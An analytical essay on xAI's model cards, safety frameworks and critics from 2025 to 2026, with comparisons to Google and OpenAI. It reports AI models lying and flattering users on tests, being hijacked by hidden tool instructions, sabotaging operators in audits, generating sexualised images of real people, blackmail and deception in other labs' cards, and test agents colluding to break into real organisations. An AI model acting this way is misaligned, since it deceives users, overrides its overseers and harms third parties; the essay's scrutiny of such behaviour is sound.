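| Government customers | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps some |
| Letters from politicians | Probably none | Probably none |
| Work already under way | Made it possible | Made it possible, if Hendrycks was right |

xAI would very likely have published a framework in 2025 even if Barak and Marks had said nothing. It had promised one, and by signing the safety chapter it had taken on a further reason to have one. The criticism may have brought the date forward by a few weeks.

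The card is better evidence that the criticism had an effect. No deadline or law clearly required xAI to publish one for a model already on the market, and it had never done so for Grok 3. The critics had complained in July specifically that the card was missing. This still supports only a modest claim, because xAI would soon need documentation for its next model anyway and may have decided to start with its flagship. The antisemitic posts probably contributed too, both by prompting the internal work that Kim describes and by drawing attention to the critics.

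Dated records would settle most of this. xAI's test logs would show whether it ran the tests before 9 July, and the first draft of the model card would show whether anyone had planned to publish one before the criticism began. Emails about the decision to publish would be better evidence, especially any that mention the posts, Fortune's questions or the AI Office. Kim's case might make some of these records public, since each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. His lawyers would have good reason to ask for messages about Grok 4's safeguards and the testing of Grok Code, but less reason to ask why xAI published a model card. A settlement could also keep everything private.

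## xAI's safety reports and conduct from September 2025 to August 2026

xAI kept publishing model cards after the summer of 2025, whatever made it start. By August 2026 it had published at least seven more, and the later ones report more safety tests than the Grok 4 card did. But it also dropped the only two numerical limits it had ever set for itself. And in January 2026 Grok caused a bigger scandal than the antisemitic posts, with a feature that none of the cards covers.

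### Release dates and card dates

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Since then, xAI has also called itself SpaceXAI, and it uses that name in its two latest cards. The table shows the five main models after Grok Code Fast 1.

| Model | Public release | Card | Days between | Main risks tested | Lies on MASK | Outside safety testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 Sep 2025 | 19 Sep 2025 | 0 | Biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | None named |
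| Grok 4.1 | 17 Nov 2025 | 17 Nov 2025 | 0 | The same | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | None named |
| Grok 4.20 | Feb 2026 (beta) | 7 Apr 2026 | About 50 | The same, plus sabotage | 27%, on a modified test | Yes, unnamed |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 | Biology, chemistry, hacking, nuclear refusals | 0.67%, with new grading | None named |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 Aug 2026 | 12 Aug 2026 | 0 | The same as Grok 4.5 | 1.90%, with new grading | Scale AI, and others unnamed |

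xAI published three of the five cards on the day it announced the model. The zero for Grok 4.1 is slightly generous, because xAI had quietly been giving the model to a growing share of its users since 1 November.

The other two cards came out after their models were released. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that the model was already available to the public in its apps. Grok 4.5 is the clearer case because it had a proper launch, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered on 8 July. Park (2026) noted in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that the model came out with no card and no safety benchmarks, while OpenAI had published a detailed system card for GPT-5.6. Barak and Marks had made the same complaint about an xAI flagship a year earlier.

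The delay was six days this time, down from 42 for Grok 4. But California's SB 53 now requires a report by the time of release, so the delay looks like a breach unless xAI had published the required information elsewhere. California doesn't seem to have brought a case over it.

On its *Trust & Safety* web page, xAI says it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. This is roughly true if cards published a few weeks after a model's release count. The cards also cover some smaller releases. Microsoft, which sells Grok through its Azure cloud service, refers customers to xAI cards for Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3.

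### Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1

Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper version of Grok 4 that can answer with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was 63%, the second time in a month that an xAI model had exceeded the company's 50% limit. xAI published the score without mentioning the limit, as it had with Grok Code Fast 1.

xAI found that adding three sentences telling the model to answer truthfully cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, both still over the limit in its own policy. xAI left these sentences out of the prompt it deployed and recommended that developers who care about truthfulness add them.

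Grok 4 Fast also did worse than Grok 4 on political bias. On xAI's scale, where 1 means significant bias, Grok 4 had scored 0.36, while Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without. xAI wrote in the same Grok 4 Fast model card that it had added safeguards for political objectivity. The next two cards included no bias test. The Grok 4.5 card included a similar test, in which 20.4% of answers showed bias, but the Grok 4.6 card did not. xAI advertises Grok as maximally truth-seeking, so one would expect it to measure political bias every time.

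xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contains a correction. While testing the new model, the company realised that it had run its earlier refusal tests on the English prompts only, by mistake. The perfect refusal scores of Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast therefore said nothing about other languages. On all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the criminal requests with reasoning and 5% without. Oddly, it answered fewer when xAI added a jailbreak. Perhaps an obvious trick makes the model more suspicious, but xAI didn't explain it.

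Nobody outside xAI could have found this error, and the company deserves credit for reporting it. The episode is also a decent argument for publishing model cards, since staff have some reason to check numbers they have to publish.

The same card has the first published figures relevant to the Risk Management Framework's other limit, which was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The filter that screens users' messages let through 3% of restricted biology requests and no restricted chemistry requests. When xAI added text designed to fool the filter, the rates rose to 20% for biology and 12% for chemistry. The filter alone therefore seems to have met the limit for plain requests but not for requests written to get around it, and xAI never specified which kind the limit covered. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate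 on the web* gave the 3% as 0.03%, apparently mistaking the fraction 0.03 for a percentage.

Grok 4.1 narrowly met the MASK limit, with dishonesty rates of 49% with reasoning and 46% without, but it lied more often than Grok 4 had. It was also much more sycophantic, dropping a correct answer to agree with a user in 19% of cases with reasoning and 23% without, up from 7% for Grok 4. The Decoder reported both increases alongside the emotional intelligence scores that xAI was promoting. xAI's examples included a tender reply to someone who missed their cat. A warmer model that agrees with people more readily resembles what had worried Barak about the companions, though the sycophancy test covers only factual questions.

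### Grok 4.20 and the alignment audit

The Grok 4.20 card is probably the best safety document xAI has published. The company ran an alignment audit, in which one AI model puts another through invented situations to see whether it misbehaves. Stein-Perlman had recommended this method the previous August. xAI based its tool on Petri 2.0, which Anthropic researchers had released. It also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to check for deception and scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), but didn't name the evaluators or publish their findings.

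These are the main audit results, with two of the older tests above them. All figures are rates of bad behaviour, so lower is better.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 (reasoning) | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking attempts that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 2% | 5% | 33% |
| Harmful multi-step tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Helped with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Helped with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
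| Confirmed a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Sabotaged the people it worked for, unprompted | 23% | 22% | 14% |

The sabotage row shows how often the model took action against its operator on its own initiative when xAI gave it a lot of freedom and evidence that the operator was doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village. The worry is that a model that overrides its operators for good reasons might also do it for bad ones.

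The most alarming result is in the first row. A third of the attempts to hijack Grok 4.20 with instructions hidden in its tools succeeded, compared with one in twenty for its predecessor. xAI attributed some of the worse results to the model following instructions more closely, which is plausible. But it didn't comment on the increase in hijacking, and it left older models' scores out of the card's hijacking table, though it included them in the other tables, so readers have to open two older cards to notice the change. Next to the score, xAI wrote that safety training "is able to greatly improve" the system's robustness, repeating a sentence from the Grok 4.1 card.

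xAI also repeated the old card's statement that the model does worse than human experts on a set of questions about genetic cloning. That is now wrong, since xAI's own table shows Grok 4.20 scoring 67% and the human experts 60%. The error suggests that xAI may not have checked the card carefully before publishing it.

xAI used a modified version of the MASK test without describing the modification, so it's hard to tell how much of the apparent improvement from 49% to 27% is real.

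Three weeks later, while testifying in court in late April, Musk was asked about an OpenAI "safety card." He smiled and replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" xAI had published at least five such cards by then, and he may have been joking.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

The early cards cover very little besides safety. But in the introduction to its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), SpaceXAI says the card's primary purpose is "to detail the capabilities" of the model, so that customers know where it is most useful. The first half compares Grok with its competitors on coding, office work and search, and the safety tests start on page 14 of 22. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives nearly the same purpose, and its safety results take up about eleven of roughly forty pages.

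The change of purpose did not shrink the testing, at least by volume. The Grok 4.5 card has fifteen separate safety evaluations and the Grok 4.6 card has eighteen, against eleven scores in the main table for Grok 4. Several are new and worth having:

- requests for help with self-harm, including in longer conversations;
- child safety, where neither model complied with any request;
- radiological and nuclear weapons, which xAI had declined to test for in 2025;
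- jailbreaks that build up over many turns, which is closer to what a real attacker does. Grok 4.6 gave in to 1% of these.

Testing for loss of control shrank. The alignment audit disappeared after one appearance, and the tests of hijacking, harmful multi-step tasks and manipulation are also gone. The only such tests left in the Grok 4.6 card are a MASK variant and a sycophancy test. The missing hijacking score concerns me most, because Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are built to work through other people's files and code for hours, and the last published figure was 33%.

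Stein-Perlman had faulted xAI in 2025 for not measuring whether Grok could speed up AI research. xAI now measures this under the heading "R&D enablement", but presents it as a selling point rather than a danger, with higher scores counted as better. On an internal set of 29 tasks from its engineers' daily work, Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, ahead of every competitor in the chart. SpaceXAI also describes giving an early version of Grok 4.6 the job of making itself run faster. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible changes and submitted seven, three of which now run in production. The gains were small, between 1.5% and 3.1%, but the card doesn't discuss a model improving the system it runs on as a safety matter.

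xAI wrote that Grok 4.6's biology scores are below the "safety thresholds" in its framework, and that this indicates limited help "for an already-trained actor". Grok 4.6 got 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the score of expert virologists. The February 2025 draft of the framework gave 15% as an example threshold. The version in force in August 2026 has no numerical threshold for this test or any other, so nobody outside xAI can check the claim. The claim is also about trained actors, while the greatest worry is people without training, whom the UK's testers had mentioned in the passage that xAI deleted from the Grok 4 card.

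The company corrected its Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards within a week of publishing each. The first version of the Grok 4.5 card charted hacking ability, with Grok at 80.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.0% because Claude had refused to take part. The revised SpaceXAI card of 20 July gives Opus 4.8 a score of 78.1%, from tests without safeguards, and adds two models that beat Grok. Five days after releasing Grok 4.6, xAI corrected its results on hacking refusals, self-harm and MASK, and listed the changes at the front of the card. Listing them was a clear improvement on August 2025, when xAI edited the Grok 4 card without announcing it.

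xAI also let outsiders test Grok 4.6 for hacking ability with the safeguards off, and wrote that they confirmed its own results. Again it didn't name them. The exception is Scale AI, a data and testing company, which ran the radiological and nuclear refusal test.

### What became of the limit on lying

xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (FAIF), dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI (2025) states in it that the framework complies with the new law, and takes over the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

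Most of the text is the same as in August, including both numerical limits, the list of things xAI "may publish" and the clause under which benefits can outweigh risks. xAI promised to add more thresholds.

The document ends with a disclosure of training data under AB 2013, the California law that xAI had sued to stop the day before. xAI disclosed little, writing that its models learned from "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (chunks of text) and naming no dataset. But it did give the approximate date when each model's training began, which for Grok 4 was around September 2024. The February 2025 draft applied only to models not yet in development, so read literally it never covered Grok 4, and xAI must have known that when it published the draft.

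The revision that took effect on 30 June 2026 is almost a new document. xAI (2026) adopted the four risk areas of the EU code of practice, which are weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In several ways it is stricter than what came before:

- xAI will release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and has to make that judgement beforehand.
- It will do a full risk assessment at least once a year.
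- The section with the clause about benefits outweighing risks is gone.
- So is the claim that its security would stop any motivated thief short of a government, which Stein-Perlman had found hard to believe.
- It treats hacking as a core risk, and concedes that leading models can already give attackers meaningful help.

xAI also removed the numbers and the section on public transparency. It refers to "risk tiers" and "safety margins" without specifying them, and doesn't mention MASK. It promised to document its assessments, but not to publish them. Two weeks later, xAI confirmed in the Grok 4.5 card that it had demoted MASK, describing the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

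xAI more likely dropped the limit because it rewrote the framework to match the European code and did not carry the numbers over than because its models kept failing. The failures were in August and September 2025, xAI renewed the limit in December, and Grok 4.20 was well within it by April.

There is a decent case against the old limit, because the original grading could count role-playing as lying. xAI now uses a version it calls MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This excludes cases like the zoo's marketing assistant, the kind Stein-Perlman had objected to. The scores fell to 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. But xAI hasn't published scores for the same model under both gradings, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the drop came from more honest models and how much from more lenient grading.

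xAI's 2026 framework dropped a bad limit without setting a new one, so readers can no longer check the score in a model card against a limit.

### The sexualised images of January 2026

In the last days of December 2025, X users found that they could reply to a photo of someone and ask Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini, and Grok would post the resulting image publicly. Most of the targets were women who had posted pictures of themselves, and some of the targets were children.

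The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate doesn't separate edited photos of real people from images of invented people, so the number of real victims is smaller and unknown.

xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to restrict the bot's image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government's reply was that this turned an unlawful feature into a premium one. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, for anyone, and that it would block such images in places where they are illegal.

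By then the authorities had started to act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later and then ordered the company to stop. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. In early February French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris as part of an inquiry that had begun before the images appeared and covered much else. Musk called the search a political attack. The restrictions of 14 January came before the Commission's investigation and the Paris search, so they could have been a response only to the earlier pressure.

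Common Sense Media tested the phone app, the website and the account on X, and published a rating of "Unacceptable" on 22 January. It found poor age checks and failing content moderation in a product that Apple's store rated suitable for ages 13 and up.

The scandal started in the same week that xAI finished the FAIF, which again gave the Grok account on X as the company's example of managing risk in real time, by "observing and rapidly responding". xAI took about two weeks to stop the account from undressing people in images.

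Model cards of the kind xAI writes would not have prevented the scandal over Grok's images, because they cover what Grok answers in text. Such a card can cover virology well and still leave out a feature that is hurting people. In the Grok 4.20 card, published three months after the scandal, xAI mentions that the model can generate images on X through a separate tool called Grok Imagine, but reports no test of what it will draw. The 0% on child safety in the later cards likewise concerns requests the model refuses in conversation.

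### The safety team

The Washington Post reported that xAI's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Around the turn of the year, shortly before or during the image scandal, three staff responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they had left. One was Vincent Stark, the LessWrong tester's contact in July. According to CNN, Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator, but none of the three publicly gave that as a reason for leaving.

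In February 2026, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI, and another who said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged". Both were anonymous and had recently left the company, so they may not have been fair to it. Their accounts are consistent with Kim's later allegation that most of the safety team had gone.

Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety". He argued that a safety department exists to reassure outsiders, and that Tesla and SpaceX make safe products without one.

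Musk's view that safety is everyone's job has some merit. Kim's account of his time at xAI suggests that a small safety team works poorly when it has to argue with everyone else at the company. But rocket explosions are public, and outside agencies license launches and recall cars. A model's dangerous knowledge of virology is not visible in the same way, so someone has to look for it. xAI's own framework assigns each risk to a designated "risk owner", which conflicts with Musk's view. If safety was everyone's job in January, that arrangement failed to stop Grok from undressing people in images.

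The later cards are some evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation, because somebody ran those eighteen evaluations. xAI hasn't said whether they were engineers with other jobs, as Musk's remark implies, or a new team.

### Outside grades

xAI's grades barely changed after it published new safety documents, which suggests that the documents made little difference. The Future of Life Institute gave the company a D overall in July 2025, before the Grok 4 model card existed, and another D in December, after xAI had published four model cards and the new framework. The institute's expert panel grades companies on several areas, from risk assessment to governance, using their publications, survey answers and other public evidence, so publishing a weak framework can help only so much.

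Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, also from December 2025, was harsher. It gave xAI 14 points out of 100, joint last of 13 companies with the image generator Midjourney. A company gets one point for each of 100 items on which it discloses enough. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* goes through the items one by one. For example, xAI got no point for telling users that it trains on their data, although the researchers quoted the passage on user content in its policies. Many of the items concern data, computing power and business practice, which a safety card doesn't cover. The score is therefore a fair measure of general openness but a poor guide to whether the criticism of July 2025 had worked.

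Neither index tests the models, but Microsoft does before offering them to customers. On its product page, *Grok 4.3*, Microsoft warns that the model was less safe than the other models it had evaluated and sells directly through Azure, with a higher risk of hateful, sexual and violent content and of successful jailbreaks. The page gives no figures, but Microsoft has little to gain from exaggerating the risks of a product it sells.

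## Whether to aim criticism at the weakest developer

The researchers who criticised xAI in July 2025 could have picked another company. Google and OpenAI had both released models without safety reports that spring, and Meta's report on Llama 4 was thin. Critics have limited time and get limited press coverage, so the choice of target matters. The usual argument for choosing the weakest developer is that it has the most to improve, though others object that a company with a poor safety record probably doesn't care what its critics think.

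### How Google and OpenAI handled the same complaint

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it advertised the model as leading common benchmarks. On 2 April, Google DeepMind told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent breach of promises Google had made at the White House, to the G7 and at Seoul.

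On 16 April, Google published the six-page first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon". Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, on AI governance, called the card "meager" and suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety testing before the release. Google denied having broken its promises, according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025).

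By 9 May, about six weeks after the release, Google had added the dangerous capability results to the model card. Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and sets alert thresholds well below them as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, so Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Outsiders would have wanted to know this in March, so the criticism had merit.

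Google published a longer report in late June, but in August 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing it of "a troubling breach of trust". They complained, among other things, that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, which it had also declined to answer in April. DeepMind then told Nolan (2025) that the institute had tested it, as reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

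OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". This was partly fair. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks, and OpenAI (2025) published a system card for those two on 16 April. But OpenAI had also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose tests had found some risks, though none serious enough to stop its release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether the stronger model's risks were serious enough to stop its release.

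A month later, on 14 May, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with safety scores for several models. It described the scores as a "subset" of its results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. It added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT at about the same time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.99 out of 1 on standard refusals and 0.86 on harder ones, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, where o3 did better. None of the scores VentureBeat lists concerns biological weapons or hacking.

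| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Grok 4 (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Late March 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Answer about the missing report | "Forthcoming" | "Not a frontier model" | None |
| First safety scores | 16 April, after about 3 weeks | 14 May, after 30 days | 20 August, after 42 days |
| Model card | Yes, with dangerous capability results by 9 May | None | Yes, with dangerous capability results from the start |

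If the weakest developer responds least to criticism, xAI should rank last, but it doesn't clearly do so. It did worst with reporters, whom it didn't answer, but it eventually published a card for the model in question, and OpenAI didn't. xAI took about as long as Google to address dangerous capabilities.

The three cases also differ in other ways. GPT-4.1 probably needed a card less than Grok 4 did, because OpenAI had documented a stronger model the same week. Google had promised a report before Fortune published anything, so it might have produced one without the article. xAI had just been through the scandal over Grok's antisemitic posts. Still, the table makes it hard to argue that public complaints have no effect on a company like xAI.

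xAI's silence did have a cost for its critics. Once Google had told a reporter that a card was forthcoming, anyone could ask where it was. xAI said nothing that journalists could hold it to, apart from its general promises at Seoul and in its own draft framework.

### How much the weakest can improve

xAI had published no safety report at all when Grok 4 came out. A first report on such a company's models is worth a good deal more to outsiders than extra detail from a company that already publishes a lot. A 123rd page in Anthropic's card for Claude 4 would have told readers very little.

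A large gap in safety practices matters only if the company's models are capable enough to make it dangerous. Grok 4 was about as capable as its competitors' best models, so the test scores xAI was withholding were relevant. A small company with no safety documents and a mediocre model would be a much less useful target for criticism.

Criticism may also close less of the gap than people expect. xAI's first card gave real information about biology and hacking, but the company broke its new limit on lying within days, and its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute was still a D in December 2025. Critics can fairly easily get a company to publish a document, but it is much harder to make the company hire people, delay a release or give up a feature that users like, which are the improvements a weak developer needs most.

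### The penalty for disclosure

Stein-Perlman rarely criticises xAI because it does too little for him to write about, and the same applies to Meta. Ranking the companies by how many complaints he has published about each would therefore get the order backwards.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 2025 hearing on the bill, uses two cases to show that AI systems might escape human control. In an experiment, Anthropic's Claude was told that engineers would soon replace it and showed an intent to blackmail one of them over an affair. In the other case, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight so that someone would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The staff took both cases from the companies' own system cards. The passage includes no example from Grok, and xAI had published its first system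 card only three weeks earlier.

A company that cared only about its reputation might decide to test less, or to publish less of what it finds. Critics can reduce this incentive by objecting when a company publishes no report, as Barak and Marks did. xAI's missing system card was an unusually good subject for this criticism because anyone could check whether it had been published.

But when a developer hasn't published safety documents, critics can only repeat that complaint. The more interesting criticism, such as Stein-Perlman's objections to MASK and The Information's story about the broken limit, became possible only after xAI had published its framework and scores. If the July critics got xAI to publish, they also gave others much more to criticise.

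Criticizing xAI for bad published scores could discourage it from publishing, so critics need to make clear that a bad public score is better than none. Otherwise a company that starts publishing will get worse press for being open. xAI's model cards so far don't suggest that criticism has discouraged it, though the Grok 4.6 card no longer includes the hijacking test on which Grok 4.20 did very badly.

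### Defending a minimum

Criticising the weakest developer may also affect its competitors. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, describes the danger in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. In his example, Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three and launches first. Company A loses customers, so it cuts its own testing to three months, then two, then one. If public criticism makes Company B's shorter testing less advantageous, Company A has less reason to copy it.

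Bores's companies are hypothetical, but at least one real company had written something similar into its policy. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI changed its safety framework in April 2025 so that it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Under a rule like that, a release by the least careful company can directly change what a more careful one is willing to release.

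The events of 2025 don't fit this story very well, because xAI wasn't the first company to cut corners. Early in the year, OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in March, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.1 in April. xAI didn't release Grok 4 until July. When Bankston complained of "a race to the bottom", he was talking about Google. If anyone set a bad example that summer, it was the companies with better reputations.

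Lord Browne of Ladyton, one of the lawmakers behind the August letter, said they chose Google because he worried about a dangerous race "if leading companies like Google treat these commitments as optional". A smaller developer can point to a leader's lapse as evidence that the rule isn't serious, but Google would look foolish defending itself by pointing to xAI.

The lawmakers' demands also addressed a loophole that weaker companies can use. Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" while the public was already using it, and promised its full report for the final version. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as when the public gets access, and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. In February 2026 xAI released Grok 4.20 as a beta and published its model card about 50 days later. There is no sign that xAI got the idea from Google, but the public would have found it harder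 to object to "beta" if it had accepted "preview" as an excuse.

Comparing every company with the weakest one also makes the second-weakest look acceptable. In his thread, Barak counted Meta among the companies that met his standard, although safety experts had criticised its Llama 4 model card three months earlier, as Kahn and Nolan reported.

On the other hand, Barak's criticism of xAI for not publishing a system card would have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to skip one for its next flagship model. He described publishing the cards as OpenAI's practice, although OpenAI had not published one for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. He may have meant only frontier models, and OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 one. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether his criticism influenced any decision.

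### A worked example with invented numbers

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose safety practices can be measured in points, and critics have time to criticize only one of two companies.

Suppose the weaker company is 10 points short of good practice and rarely listens, so criticism has only a 5% chance of closing the gap. Criticizing it would then gain 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average. If the stronger company is 3 points short and criticism has a 30% chance of closing the gap, criticizing it would gain 0.30 × 3 = 0.9 points on average. On these numbers, the critics should focus on the stronger company rather than the weaker one.

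Criticising the weaker company may also influence other companies. If four of them each have a safety practice worth 5 points that they might drop, and seeing the criticism makes each 3 percentage points less likely to drop it, that adds 4 × 0.03 × 5 = 0.6 points. This raises the value of criticising the weaker company to 1.1 points and makes it the better target.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the effect on each bystander is 2 percentage points, the two targets are equal at 0.9, and if it is smaller, the stronger company is the better choice. Criticising the stronger company may also influence others. If it makes each of four others 1 percentage point less likely to drop the same practice, the stronger company's total rises from 0.9 to 1.1, which also makes the targets equal.

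What happened at xAI says something about some of these quantities and nothing about others:

- **The weaker company's chance of responding (5%).** xAI published a card within weeks of the July criticism, which probably contributed. Two earlier rounds of public pressure, from SaferAI and the Midas Project, had produced little. One probable success in three attempts suggests a chance well above 5%, though three attempts at a single company are a very small sample.
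- **The weaker company's gap (10 points).** The example assumes that criticism closes the whole gap or none of it. xAI closed part of it. A 20% chance of closing 4 of the 10 points would be worth 0.8, which is better than 0.5 but still below the stronger company's 0.9.
- **The stronger company's numbers (30% and 3 points).** Google filled in its report step by step under criticism, and OpenAI published some scores but no card. Both are partial successes, which is roughly what the example assumes.
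- **The effect on bystanders (3 percentage points).** Nothing that happened in 2025 measures this. If a company kept publishing because it had seen xAI criticised, outsiders saw only that it kept publishing.

The case for criticizing the weakest developer depends heavily on the bystander effect, meaning how much criticism of one company changes the behavior of others. This is the estimate with the least evidence behind it. The case holds if companies watch each other closely, but not if they mostly respond to customers and regulators.

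The example also ignores that a point of improvement is worth more at a company whose models are more capable or reach more people. And critics can write about two companies in the same week, as Marks nearly did when he admitted that OpenAI and Google "have issues". Journalists and campaigners are under more pressure to choose one company, because they usually need a single name for the headline.

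### The weakest developer as an argument for a law

xAI had published no report at launch despite voluntary promises, which is a natural argument for making reports compulsory. SB 53 does almost exactly what Barak and Marks wanted. It requires a report at release that covers the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders were involved. A system card that contains all this is enough.

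But the law's history suggests that xAI had little to do with it. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They published their report in June 2025, a month before Grok 4 was released. The staff analysis bases its case for transparency on that report, including a comparison with tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer. It notes that model cards vary widely in depth, which can make some models look safer than they are, but its section on transparency does not mention xAI.

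By September, legislators had weakened the bill to meet opponents' objections, which suggests that the scandal had not strengthened its supporters. They had dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue above which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. They might have conceded more without the scandal, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

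New York's legislature also acted before Grok 4, passing the RAISE Act, a law on safety plans for the largest AI developers, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it that autumn, when Bores published his article urging her to. He wrote that AI companies had broken voluntary commitments and undercut each other on safety, but he did not single out xAI, although it would have been an easy example. Hochul signed the act in December. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) describes it as "a new floor" for AI safety. Legislators in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced bills with similar requirements, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

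A commenter on the LessWrong test worried in July 2025 that people who doubt the risks could cite Grok as proof that a company can skip safety work and do nothing worse than offend a few people. The sexualised images of January 2026 have made that argument much harder to use, but the worry was reasonable at the time, and it applies to any campaign that uses a single embarrassing product to argue for a law about catastrophes.

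Google's lapse is probably a better argument for legislation than xAI's. Bankston made that argument in April 2025, telling Nolan and Kahn that if companies couldn't keep even their most basic voluntary promises, lawmakers would have to write requirements they "can't shirk". Legislators can blame one company's broken promise on its owner, but when Google, with far more staff and money, also publishes late, the problem looks more like one with voluntary promises in general.

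### Critics from competing companies

A rival's apparent self-interest matters little when readers can check the criticism, as they could with the missing system card. xAI never publicly accused the critics of self-interest, and Hendrycks did not question their motives. Working for competitors may have helped Barak and Marks more than it hurt them, because it brought them more press attention than nonprofits had received.

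Competitors also know better than most people what good testing involves, and can use that knowledge without attacking anyone. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its findings on 27 August, and Anthropic published its own. Anthropic's tests included GPT-4.1, and both companies loosened some external safeguards, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Anthropic therefore published an evaluation of GPT-4.1, which had no system card, four months after the model's release.

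This kind of testing is better than posts on X in most respects, since it produces data and the tested company can't easily dismiss the results as gossip. But both sides have to agree to it, and a developer with a poor safety record has the most reason to refuse. That leaves public criticism as the main way to scrutinize companies like xAI.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had safety failures of their own, which complicated their staff's standing as critics. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI realised its agents were probably responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. At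 the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

These incidents don't make the July 2025 criticism any less true, since xAI had published no safety report on Grok 4, whatever OpenAI's agents did a year later. But they do weaken the comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Barak and Marks had presented as examples of a reasonable standard. The 2026 incidents happened during safety testing, the activity the two researchers wanted xAI to take more seriously. An xAI employee could now fairly answer that OpenAI's tests had done more damage to a third party than xAI's missing tests had.

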